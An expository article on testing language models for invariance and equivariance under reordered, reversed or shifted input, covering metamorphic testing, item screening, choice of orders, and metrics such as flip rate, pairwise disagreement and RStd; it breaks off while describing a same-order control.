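# Testing language models for invariance and equivariance under shifts, permutations and reversals of their input

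## What the tests are and the terms they use

A symmetry test changes a language model's input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then compares the model's answers before and after. The answer should either stay the same (invariance) or change in a way determined by the change to the input (equivariance). Testers can shift text to other positions, reorder its parts or reverse its direction. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, points out that ordinary benchmarks don't reveal such failures because they present each question in only one form.

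Take the question "Which of these planets is the largest?" with its four options in two orders:

| Letter | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mars | Saturn |
| B | Jupiter | Mars |
| C | Venus | Jupiter |
| D | Saturn | Venus |

The second order is a cyclic rotation of the first, which moves every option one place along and the last one to the front. Suppose a model answers B to the first version. If it answers C to the second, it has picked Jupiter both times. If it answers B again, it has switched from Jupiter to Mars. A tester can compare either the planets or the letters. The chosen planet should be invariant, meaning it stays the same, while the chosen letter should be equivariant, meaning it moves with the rotation from B to C.

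Confusing the two readings can make an accurate model appear to be guessing. In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-7B 500 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark ARC-Challenge, each with its options in 16 different orders, and took a majority vote on each question. The vote was right on 94.6% of the questions when they translated each letter back to the option it stood for before counting, but on only 24.4%, chance level for four options, when they counted the raw letters. The raw count fails because the right letter changes with the order of the options, so a model that keeps choosing the right option spreads its votes over all four letters.

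### Some vocabulary for language models

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, which the model handles as an integer. Shibata (2023), in *Theory of Hallucinations based on Equivariance*, gives the example of "Apples are red and sweet.", which might become the sequence 3301, 2, 40, 3, 1, 3235, 10, 5, 7. Each token usually also has a position identifier, a number that marks its place in the sequence. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

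A logit is the raw score the model gives a candidate for the next token, and a standard formula turns the logits of all candidates into probabilities. Temperature is a number that the software divides the logits by before applying this formula. When it is close to zero, the model almost always produces the top-scoring token, and at higher values it produces less likely tokens more often. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

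### Groups, orbits and the two equations

A transformation is a defined change to an input. A set of transformations forms a group if it contains the change that does nothing, a change that undoes each change in the set, and the single change equivalent to making any two of its changes in succession. (Mathematicians also require associativity, which changes made in succession satisfy automatically.) For example, the rotations of four options by zero, one, two or three places form a group. Rotating by one place and then by three restores the original order.

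A group action is a rule for how each member of the group turns one input into another. Applying h and then g must give the same input as applying the combined change gh. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions that the group can produce from it. The planet question has four versions in its orbit under rotation, and 24 if the tester allows every order.

Invariance under a transformation g means

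f(g·x) = f(x)

and equivariance means

f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x).

The original input is x, and g·x is the input after the change g. The model is f, so f(x) is its answer to the original input and f(g·x) is its answer to the changed one. The symbol ρ(g) (read "rho of g") is how the answer should change when g is applied to the input. For the rotation in the table, ρ(g) turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. Since f(x) was B, the right-hand side of the second equation is C, and the model passes if it answers C to the changed input. If f(x) is a list of four probabilities instead of a single letter, ρ(g) reorders the list.

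Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which ρ(g) changes nothing. A tester can also convert an equivariance test into an invariance test by applying the inverse of ρ(g) to the second answer, which turns C back into B, and then checking whether the two answers match. Tahmasebi and Weber applied this inverse before their vote.

ρ(g) depends on how the tester built the test. In the table, the letters stay in place and the planets move. A tester could instead move each letter with its planet, so that the line "B. Jupiter" comes third in the list. The correct letter is then still B, and an unchanged letter counts as a pass, whereas in the table's design it counts as a failure. Readers need to know which design a study used before they can interpret its figures about letters.

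Shibata writes equivariance in a more compact form, F∘G = G∘F, which means that changing the input and then running the model gives the same result as running the model and then making the same change to its output. This form fits cases where the input and output are the same kind of thing. For example, rotating a picture should only rotate the outlines that an image model draws around the objects in it. The form does not fit a multiple-choice question, where the input is a list of options and the output is one letter, so the general equation needs a separate ρ.

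Tahmasebi and Weber state both equations for the correct answer to the task, not for the model. This is the right place to begin, because the tester has to establish that the correct answer obeys the equation before testing whether the model does.

### Permutations, reversals and shifts

A permutation puts the parts of an input in another order. An input with n parts has n! permutations (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), counting the one that keeps the original order, and they form a group. Four options have 24 orders and ten have 3,628,800. Tahmasebi and Weber note that a graph with 20 nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ relabellings. When n is large, testers therefore rarely run the whole orbit and instead use a random sample or the n rotations. Rotations need few runs and put every option in every place exactly once, but they keep most neighbours together. In the planet question, Jupiter comes directly after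 Mars in every rotation except the one that puts Jupiter first and Mars last. A model that reacts to which option precedes which could pass a rotation test and fail on a fuller set of orders.

A reversal puts a sequence in back-to-front order. A second reversal restores the original, so reversing and doing nothing form a group of two elements. A reversal is one of the n! permutations of n parts, and with only two parts it is a swap. It deserves separate treatment because direction often carries meaning. Reversing the names in "Is Nicole related to Heather?" cannot change the answer, but reversing them in "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" can, so an invariance test cannot use the second question and its reversal.

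A shift moves content a fixed number of places along the sequence without changing its internal order. Shifts do not give a full group action, because each shift is defined only for inputs that still fit in the context window afterwards. Suppose a model has a context window of 8,000 tokens and the text takes up 7,850. The tester can shift the text by 100 places, but doing so twice would push the last 50 tokens out of the window, so combining two permitted shifts does not always give a permitted one. Similarly, a text that starts at the first position cannot move any further towards the front. Wrapping the overflow round to the front would give a group action, but it would spoil the test because the end of the text would then precede its beginning. The limitation matters little in practice, since the invariance equation still makes sense wherever both versions fit, and the orbit is then the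 set of versions that fit in the window.

Each of these changes can act at different levels of the input:

| | Tokens | Larger units | Position identifiers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Put filler tokens in front of a text | Move one document from the start of a prompt to its middle | Add the same constant to every identifier |
| Permutation | Scramble the tokens of a sentence | Reorder options, premises or documents | Deal the same identifiers out to different tokens |
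| Reversal | Feed in the sequence last token first | List the sentences in the opposite order | Number the tokens from last to first |

How the correct answer should change, if at all, depends largely on the level at which the input is altered. Reordering whole options usually leaves a question intact, but scrambling its tokens usually destroys it. Changing the position identifiers is the cleanest way to test how a model uses position, because it leaves the text unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals that a commercial interface does not normally give. Reversing the letters of a word is not the same as reversing its tokens, because the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) will probably cut the reversed spelling in different places.

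"Permutation" can also refer to a change that leaves the order of the input intact. Shibata, for example, permutes the dictionary that assigns integers to characters, as in a substitution cipher.

### Why the tests need no answer key

Both equations compare the model's outputs with each other, and neither includes the correct answer. Software engineers used comparisons of this kind well before language models existed. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) considers programs that lack a test oracle, meaning a practical way to decide whether a given output is right. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points of a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that the path is the shortest. But if all links run both ways, the shortest route from y to x must be exactly as long as the one from x to y, so running the program in both directions can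 expose a fault. The test doesn't work for networks with one-way links, because the two lengths may then differ even when the program is correct.

Another example from Chen and colleagues involves both invariance and equivariance, though they don't use those terms. A program solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b. In an invariance test, the tester swaps two rows of the matrix A and the matching entries of b, which should leave the solution unchanged. In an equivariance test, the tester swaps two columns of A, which should swap the two corresponding entries of the solution. Chen and colleagues show a faulty program that solves one three-by-three system correctly but fails on the same system with two rows swapped. Substituting the first solution back into the equations would not have revealed the fault, because that solution was correct.

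Machine learning researchers took up the method in the following decade. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008) lists six simple changes whose effect on an output a tester can often predict, including adding a constant to numerical values, permuting the order of the data and reversing it. The position shift in the table above applies the first of these changes to position identifiers, adding the same constant to each one.

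*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) drew on this tradition to test language models with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one place name with another in a complaint about an airline. Its directional tests make a change that should move the prediction a certain way. For example, adding "You are lame." to the complaint should not make its measured sentiment more positive. Directional tests are looser than equivariance, which specifies the new answer exactly and not only the direction in which it may move. Invariance and directional tests both work on unlabelled text. One invariance test only reordered the input, by swapping two questions that a model had to classify as duplicates or not. BERT and RoBERTa, two models of that period, changed their predictions in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases respectively.

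These tests are attractive largely because they save work. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) stresses that a tester can write the expected relation once and use it to check any number of automatically generated pairs. His group ran about 560,000 such tests, built on 36 relations, on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes-2, all models from before 2025. The models failed 18% on average. That figure is too high, because only about 62% of the 937 violations the group examined by hand were real faults. Sometimes a paraphrase or misspelling had changed the meaning, or two differently worded answers were both acceptable. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question avoids the problem of wording, since the tester only has to check whether two letters match. But reordering can still make a question invalid, for instance when an option reads "all of the above", so testers have to screen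 their items.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Without an answer key, these tests can prove that a model made an error but not that its answers are correct. If a question has one correct answer and the model gives two different ones across its orbit, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. But as Murphy warned, both outputs can be as predicted and both incorrect. A model that picks Mars in every order of the planet question passes whether or not Mars is correct. A model that picks the letter B every time fails, so it matters whether the test compares letters or the answers they stand for. RoBERTa's answers were steady when the two questions changed places, but it failed every item of a separate labelled test in which pairs like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" should have counted as different questions.

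How much the difference between consistency and correctness matters depends on how hard the task is for the model. Atta-Duncan gave five systems 3,600 arithmetic word problems, each with its quantities written in different but equal forms (0.5 or 1/2, 2 m or 200 cm), and counted separately the orbits that were correct in every version and those that were consistent, whether right or wrong. For Mistral Small 4, the weakest of the five, 84.8% of orbits were correct in every version and 85.1% were consistent. For every system, at most 0.3% of orbits had the same wrong answer in every version. But the problems were easy. Every system solved at least 96% of them in their standard form, which left little room for stable mistakes, so these results don't show that consistency can stand in for correctness on harder tasks.

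Tahmasebi and Weber found such mistakes on a harder task, deciding whether a small graph contains a cycle. All four models they tested tended to answer "yes" for graphs without cycles, however the graph was written down. Comparing a model's answers across versions of the input cannot reveal a bias that affects all of them equally, so finding one requires labelled answers.

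## Building a test: transformations, expected answers and items to exclude

A tester builds a symmetry test in six steps: choose the unit to move, state how the correct answer should change, if at all, remove the items for which that statement is false, choose the orders to run, fix that list before running any model, and map every answer back to the original content. The first three steps need the most care, because a mistake there produces apparent model failures that the tester caused.

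### The unit to move

The unit should be the smallest part of the input that keeps its meaning when moved. In a multiple-choice question this is usually the whole option, and in a prompt with several documents it is the whole document. Within a sentence the choice is harder. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) worked with Hindi and Malayalam, whose speakers can arrange the parts of a sentence in many ways without changing what it states. They cannot break up the parts themselves, just as an English speaker cannot turn "United States of America" into "America States of United". The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro group the words of 1,319 school maths problems into blocks, and then shuffled the blocks within each sentence. No block could cross a punctuation mark or certain conjunctions, since these determine which clause a phrase belongs to.

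All six models that Nhayakkat and colleagues tested solved fewer of the reordered problems. With instructions to reason step by step and no worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 84.0% to 73.6% in Hindi, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.6% to 25.4%. How much of this drop reflects a weakness in the models depends on whether the reordered problems kept their meaning. To check this, Nhayakkat and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the problems and also used four embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. In Hindi, the reordered problems were about 98% similar to the originals, compared with 87% to 93% for fully random word orders. In Malayalam, three of the four embedding models scored the careful reordering less than one percentage point above the random one, so those scores cannot show that it preserved the meaning. Having native speakers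 solve a sample of the reordered problems would be more convincing.

### The expected answer

The next step is to write down how the change to the input should affect the correct answer. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, write the equivariance equation as g(P(x)) = P(f(x)), where P is the model, f the change to the input and g the expected change in the output. In most of their tests g leaves the answer unchanged, but in their negation test it reverses the answer. Their example asks whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami, and then whether it would be "not uncommon". "Not uncommon" means common, so the correct answer is no both times, and a model that answers correctly would fail the test. Trying the rule by hand on a few items would catch this kind of error before the rule is applied to thousands.

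Reordering needs the same check because its expected effect depends on the task. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched the literature from 1998 to June 2024 for metamorphic relations, which are rules of the form "if the input changes like this, the output should change like that". They found 1,024 papers, kept the 44 that stated such rules for language systems, and extracted 191 relations covering 24 tasks. The collection includes several reorderings:

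| Change to the input | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences of a text | Same answer |
| Reverse the order of the sentences in a passage that a question is about | Same answer |
| Swap two entities in a symmetrical relation, such as "is married to" | Same relation |
| Swap two entities in an asymmetrical relation, such as "is the parent of" | Opposite relation |
| Change the order of actions | Different answer |
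| Shuffle the words within a sentence given to a fake-news detector | Different confidence |

Requiring only a different answer is weaker than requiring equivariance, because any change passes, even one to another wrong answer. When the tester can work out the new answer, the test should require that answer.

The tester should also keep the instructions unchanged. Cho and colleagues treat an input as a text plus a prompt that explains the task, and they change only the text. If both changed, the tester could not tell which one caused a different answer.

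### Items to exclude

Reordering the options leaves the correct option unchanged for most questions, but not all. Suppose the question "Which of these are planets?" has the options Mars, Jupiter, Venus and "all of the above". In last place, "all of the above" is correct because it covers all three planets. In second place it covers only one, and in first place it covers none, so a model is right to stop choosing it after the move. "Both A and C" causes the same problem when the options move but the letters stay in place, as can any option defined by its relation to the others. Testers can often keep such items by rewording the option as "all of these", or by leaving it in last place and permuting the other three, which allows 6 of the 24 orders.

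Some questions refer to an item by its position in the prompt, so reordering the items can change the correct answer. For example, if a question asks for the color of the car in "the second image", and that image shows a red car, swapping it with a picture of a blue car changes the answer from red to blue. Phrases such as "the previous paragraph" and "the latter" also depend on order. Giving each picture a name that moves with it, and using that name in the question, keeps the correct answer the same.

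The order of a ranked list carries information. If a prompt says that runners finished in the order Amir, Beth, Carla and asks who won, reversing the list should change the model's answer from Amir to Carla. Rankings are harder to spot when the prompt doesn't mention them. Search results, for example, usually list the best match first, so a model that gives the first result more weight may be using real evidence. A tester who wants to count that as an error should state in the prompt that the order is arbitrary.

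The order of sentences in a narrative implies the order of events. "Omar moved to Lyon. Omar learned to cook." suggests that Omar learned to cook in Lyon, but with the sentences swapped, he seems to have learned before he moved. A model is therefore right to change its answer about where he learned. If both sentences included dates, they could be swapped without changing the answer.

Shuffling sentences can change what a pronoun refers back to. In "Ruth is a nurse. Clara is a pilot. She lives in Leeds.", most readers will take "she" to be Clara. If the first two sentences swap places, most readers will take "she" to be Ruth, so the answer to "Who lives in Leeds?" should change too. Replacing the pronoun with the name before shuffling prevents this.

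Reordering can also turn one valid item into another, as when "house boat" becomes "boat house". In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and had models restore the usual order. To avoid this problem, they removed every expression whose characters could form another established one. Five native speakers for each language voted on the items, and the full screening reduced about 4,000 candidates to 3,543. Reversals of relations need a similar screen, because many relations don't hold in reverse. If Ann admires Bob, it doesn't follow that Bob admires Ann.

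A text search for words like "above", "both", "former", "previous" and "second" will find many of the explicit references, but a person needs to check narratives and pronouns. The tester should finish screening before running any model and report how many items were removed. If the tester inspects only the items on which a model's answer changed, the screening can remove failures but never passes, which lowers the failure rate.

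### Which orders to run

With four units, it is often practical to run every order. Kang and colleagues ran all 23 scrambled orders of each expression, for a total of 81,489 inputs per model. Testing 1,000 four-option questions takes 24,000 runs with every order, or 4,000 with rotations only.

Rotations can reveal a preference for a place, but they keep most neighbours together. Four options have 12 possible pairs of neighbours (Mars then Jupiter, Jupiter then Mars, and so on), and the rotations contain only 4 of them. Another set of four orders contains all 12:

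1. Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Venus
2. Jupiter, Venus, Mars, Saturn
3. Venus, Saturn, Jupiter, Mars
4. Saturn, Mars, Venus, Jupiter

A balanced Latin square is a set of orders in which each planet appears in each position once and directly after every other planet once. For n planets, n orders are enough if n is even, but an odd n usually needs 2n. Any chosen order, such as the original, can be included by swapping planet names throughout the set. For four options, there is little reason to prefer rotations, since the square also uses four orders and additionally balances which option directly follows which.

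| Set of orders | Runs with 4 options | Runs with 10 options | Options in places | Pairs of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | Each in each place equally often | All, equally often |
| Rotations | 4 | 10 | Each in each place once | 4 of 12, or 10 of 90 |
| Balanced Latin square | 4 | 10 | Each in each place once | All, once each |
| Random sample of k orders | k | k | Uneven when k is small | Uneven when k is small |

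Testers usually take a random sample of orders when there are many units or when they suspect an effect that depends on the whole arrangement. A small sample can leave out some placements. With four random orders of four options, for example, there is a 32% chance that a given option never appears in a given place. A small sample can also miss rare failures. If a model fails on 5% of an item's orders, a test of 20 random orders has a 36% chance of missing the failure, and a test of 60 has about a 5% chance. Failure counts from tests with different numbers of orders are not comparable, because more orders give a model more chances to fail.

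Testers can also control how far the sampled orders depart from the original. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) describes a method based on the Mallows model, a probability distribution over permutations:

P(π) = exp(−θ · d(π, π₀)) / Z

Here d is the distance between the permutation π and the original order π₀, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and θ is set by the tester to control the amount of disorder. A large positive θ leaves the order almost intact, zero makes all orders equally likely, and a large negative θ gives nearly complete reversals. At θ = 1, "the robot paints the cat" might become "robot the paints cat the". Testing several values of θ shows how much disorder a model tolerates, which completely random orders alone cannot show. In that study, all sentences of the same length received the same permutation.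 Drawing a new permutation for each item is safer for a symmetry test, because the result for a given length then doesn't depend on a single draw.

### Fixing the list and mapping answers back

The tester should save the list of orders before running any model and use the same list for every model. Otherwise, the tester could make a model look better or worse than it is by searching through a modest number of orders. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that trying 64 to 128 orders of the worked examples in a prompt is enough to find one that gives most of the accuracy of the best order. Nhayakkat and colleagues avoided the problem by generating five sets of orders from fixed random seeds and reporting the mean and spread over all five.

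To map answers back, the tester records which original option stood in each place in each run. In the second order of the planet question in the previous section (Saturn, Mars, Jupiter, Venus), the stored list is 4, 1, 2, 3, because Saturn was originally fourth, Mars first, Jupiter second and Venus third. If the model answers C, the tester reads the third entry, which is 2, and finds that the model chose the original second option, Jupiter. A likely programming error is to apply the permutation in the wrong direction, by looking up where the original third option went. Testing the code only on swaps won't reveal this error, because a swap is its own inverse, so the tester should also try a rotation. A good final check is to run a dummy model that always chooses Jupiter, which should pass every item, and one that always answers B, which should fail every item.

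### How many reported failures are false alarms

Even a careful test will report some failures that are not errors. In the study by Cho and colleagues that Terragni summarised, 62% of the failures checked by hand were real. (The paper gives the size of the checked sample as both 937 and 967.) Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of their 191 relations and applied them to 1,000 items from each of four datasets, which covered questions about a passage, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither), sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities. The average failure rate was 18%, and the rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. Among the tasks, questions about a passage had the lowest rate, 12%, and naming the relation between entities had the highest, 32%.

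False alarms most often occurred because the change to the input altered the text too much or too little. For example, one misspelling that was meant to be harmless turned "capital" into "apitpul". Comparing free-text answers also caused false alarms. Cho and colleagues used a similarity score and counted two answers as equivalent if they scored above 0.8. In the questions about a passage, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the score failed to match "unknown" with another phrase that meant the same thing. Natural language inference had no false alarms of this kind, since the answer is always one of three labels.

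Random variation also causes false alarms, and the figures from Cho and colleagues give reason to doubt their conclusion that it was not a major concern. One of their 36 relations left the input unchanged, yet the models failed it in 10% of 11,206 cases. When sentences were shuffled, the models failed in 14% of 5,178 cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the unchanged inputs came from all four tasks and the shuffled ones from only two, but much of the apparent effect of shuffling may be chance. When the researchers repeated the 99,099 failed cases until each had ten runs, only 28% failed every time, and 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer.

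The study also used labelled answers to see what the tests missed. In about 37% of cases, the model's answer to the original input was wrong according to the label. The model still passed the metamorphic test in nearly three quarters of these cases, usually because it made a similar mistake on the changed input. In another 11% of cases, the original answer was right but the model failed the test, so checking only the original answers against labels would have missed these failures.

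### The opposite control

A model that ignores word order, called a bag-of-words model, would get a perfect score on many invariance tests because it would receive the same collection of words each time and give the same answer. If a test asks for the name of the largest planet, the model has a flip rate of zero whether or not it knows the answer. If the test asks for a letter instead, the model cannot tell which letter belongs to which planet, so it gives the same letter for every order. That letter stands for a different planet in each of the four rotations, so the model is right exactly once.

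A good invariance score therefore needs a companion test in which changing the order should change the answer. Suppose a text states that Sean is hurting Ethan, and the tester asks "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?". A bag-of-words model gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets one right and one wrong. The failure is much easier to see if the tester counts only pairs with both answers right, because the model then scores 0% instead of the 50% it gets when each question counts separately.

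Cho and colleagues found such a contrast when they swapped the two entities in a relation. The models failed in 6% of cases when the relation was symmetrical and should have stayed the same, but in 80% when it was asymmetrical and should have become its opposite. They list the asymmetrical swap among the tests with many failures and few false alarms. A tester who ran only the symmetrical swap would have concluded that the models handled the order of the entities well.

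It also helps to vary word order and meaning separately. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) does this by comparing sentences with a base such as "The lawyer saved the author". "The author was saved by the lawyer" reverses the order of the nouns but keeps the meaning, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammatical form but reverses the meaning. A model that relies on meaning should treat the passive sentence as closer to the base, while one that relies on grammatical form would treat the active sentence as closer. A model that relies only on the order of the nouns would treat both as equally far from the base, since both put the author first.

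A control can also rule out the possibility that a model has only learned to associate two names. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) describes models that learned facts of the form "A > B" and could then retrieve A from B. The researchers also gave the models the false beginning "B >". The models never completed it with A, so they had learned the direction of the relation as well as the link between the names.

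### Word scrambling

Shuffling all the words of a sentence usually destroys its meaning, so a model that gives the same answer afterwards has probably not relied on word order. But it is hard to define the right answer for a meaningless sentence. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) describes three possible responses in natural language inference. A model could treat scrambled sentences as meaningless and always answer "neutral", fail to interpret them and spread its answers evenly over the three labels, or ignore word order and answer as it did before. A bag-of-words model would do the last, so scrambling would never make a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct.

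Sinha and colleagues scrambled each item in 100 ways, let no word keep its original place, and left out items with very short sentences. RoBERTa-large, which they had fine-tuned for the task, labelled 90.6% of the intact items correctly. For those items, it also gave the right label to 70.7% of the scrambled versions, well below the 100% a bag-of-words model would score but far above the one third expected by chance. The paper's best-known figure, that at least one of the 100 scrambled versions received the right label for 98.7% of the items, is less informative, because someone guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. Two human experts labelled 200 scrambled items and got 58% and 38% right. The researchers had chosen those 200 because RoBERTa labelled them all correctly, so the comparison overstates its lead over the experts.

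Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, ran a similar experiment with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks with two possible answers. They kept only items that a model had answered correctly, balanced the two answers so that chance was 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each item. On five tasks, between 76% and 89% of the answers stayed correct. On the sixth, deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 50.7%. To compare tasks, they defined a sensitivity score,

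s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the accuracy expected by chance. A score of 0 means that shuffling made no difference, and 1 means that it reduced the model to guessing. The grammar task scored 0.99, and a task about whether a passage answers a question scored 0.21.

These results reflect the tasks as well as the models. A film review that contains the word "thrilling" is probably positive in any order, so a model doesn't need word order to classify it. The same kinds of model did respond to word order when the task was about grammar. Pham and colleagues got a more troubling result when they swapped two random nouns, which often changes a sentence's meaning and leaves it grammatical. Models that had to decide whether two questions were duplicates kept their original answer in 87% of cases.

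All of these models are from before 2021, and the researchers had fine-tuned each of them for a single task. Recent experiments on larger models scramble different material, so their figures do not continue the same series. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the words of a model's own written reasoning, left the question intact, and made the model answer at once. The results on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions were as follows:

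| Model | Mathematics: intact → shuffled | Programming: intact → shuffled | Science: intact → shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 77.7% | 55.9% → 0.3% | 58.1% → 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 62.2% | 50.3% → 31.1% | 71.2% → 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% → 89.7% | 63.5% → 27.2% | 78.8% → 69.7% |

When random words replaced the reasoning, accuracy in mathematics was at most 3.3%, so the models were using the shuffled text. But that text usually contained the final answer, and hiding its digits reduced accuracy to zero. The mathematics result therefore shows only that a model can find a number in a jumble of words, not that it can understand scrambled sentences. Shuffling harmed OLMo and DeepSeek far more in programming, where the order of the parts matters, than in mathematics, although GPT-OSS lost more percentage points in mathematics.

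Models' internal representations also seem to depend on word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the representations that different models form of the same sentences. Agreement between models was 0.47 when both received intact sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases, but only 0.22 when one received scrambled words. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer and more in deeper layers. This is evidence against the idea that current models treat a sentence as a bag of words, but it doesn't show how much their answers depend on order.

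Scrambling a text removes its word order and also makes it look unlike normal writing, and either change can lower performance. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that full scrambling brought two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, close to zero at predicting missing words, and warns that both changes contribute.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because a capable model may put the words back in order before answering. *Word Form Matters* (2025) studies such repair for words with scrambled letters. Kang and colleagues measured it for their four-character expressions. Without written reasoning, none of their twelve models restored more than about 31% of the scrambled inputs, but written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 20% to 62%. A tester who scrambles words should therefore run the test with and without written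 reasoning, and separately ask the model to restore the original sentence. If the model can restore it, an unchanged answer is not evidence that the model ignores word order.

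## Scoring a test and separating order effects from chance

After mapping the answers back to the original content, the tester has a grid with one row per item and one column per order. Several metrics can turn this grid into a score, and two models can match on one metric while differing widely on another. The tester also needs to measure chance variation, because a model may give different answers even when the input doesn't change.

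### Five metrics

| Metric | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of items whose answers are not all the same | On how many items did the answer change at all? |
| Pairwise disagreement | Share of pairs of orders that give different answers, averaged over items | How likely are two orders to give different answers? |
| RStd | Spread of accuracy across the places where the correct option can stand | Does accuracy depend on where the correct option stands? |
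| Mean accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | How often is the model right in a typical order? |
| All-orders accuracy | Share of items with the right answer in every order | On how many items is the model right whatever the order? |

For N items and K orders, let yᵢₖ be the answer to item i in order k, after mapping back, and let cᵢ be the correct answer. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false.

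Flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₖ are not all the same]

Mean accuracy = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ [yᵢₖ = cᵢ]

All-orders accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢₖ = cᵢ for every k]

For pairwise disagreement, let nₐ be the number of orders in which an item received answer a. The item's score is

D = 1 − Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / K(K − 1)

and the test's score is the average over all items. If a model answers A in five orders and B in one, D is 1 − 20/30, or one third.

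The tester can compute flip rate and pairwise disagreement without an answer key. With a key, the tester can also sort the items into three groups: right in every order, flipped, and wrong in the same way in every order. The share of items in the last group, the stable mistakes, is 100% minus the flip rate and the all-orders accuracy.

RStd applies only to multiple-choice questions. If rⱼ is the accuracy when the correct option stands in place j, and r̄ is the average over all n places, then

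RStd = √( (1/n) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)² )

Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the result about 15% larger with four options.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, calculate RStd from all rotations, so that each question's correct option appears once in every position. If RStd is calculated from a single order, hard questions may happen to have their correct options in the same position, and their difficulty would then be mistaken for position bias. Hanna and Feng found an example in 1,140 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. In 41 of them the correct answer was an option like "all of the above", and in 37 of those 41 it came last. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate each option without seeing the others, so the order could not affect its ratings. Its accuracy on questions whose correct option came last was 77.4%, and 82.6% when the "all of the above" type was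 excluded.

Models sometimes give no usable answer, for example because they reach the length limit. Hanna and Feng report accuracy both with such outputs counted as wrong and with them left out. A tester should also report flip rate both ways, since a model that answers B five times and is cut off once counts as flipped if the unfinished output is treated as a different answer, but as stable if it is left out.

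### Two worked examples

Suppose a model answers A in 90% of an item's orders and B in the other 10%. If the tester picks K orders independently at random, the probability that the item flips is

1 − 0.9ᴷ − 0.1ᴷ

because it stays stable only if all K answers are A or all are B.

| Orders run (K) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flip | 18% | 34% | 47% | 92% |

The model behaves identically in all four cases, but the flip rate still changes with K, so flip rates from tests with different K are not comparable. Average pairwise disagreement is 18% for any K.

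A tester who has the individual answers can convert a flip rate to a smaller number of orders. For an item with K answers, the probability that k of them, picked at random, are not all the same is

1 − Σₐ C(nₐ, k) / C(K, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. An item with five A's and one B always counts as flipped at six orders, but has a probability of 1/2 at three and 1/3 at two.

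The other example has four questions, each run in all four rotations. The model gets each question wrong in one rotation, and the correct option is in a different position for each of the four errors.

| | Correct option at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Question 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Question 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
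| Question 4 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The flip rate is 100%, because every question received at least two different answers. Mean accuracy is 75%, all-orders accuracy is zero and pairwise disagreement is 50%. RStd is zero, because the model is equally accurate with the correct option in each of the four places. If the model instead gets every question wrong only when the correct option is at D, the other four scores stay the same but RStd rises to 43 percentage points. The flip rate alone therefore cannot distinguish a general position bias from reactions that differ between questions, and RStd alone can miss instability altogether. Hanna and Feng found that the two measures also diverge in real models.

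### The same-order control

The item with a 90% chance of A would flip just as often if the order had no effect and the model simply answered B in one run out of ten. A flip rate alone cannot tell these cases apart. The tester therefore needs a same-order control, which runs the unchanged input as many times as the test runs different orders. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, subtract one flip rate from the other:

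Δ = flip rate across K orders − flip rate across K runs of the same order

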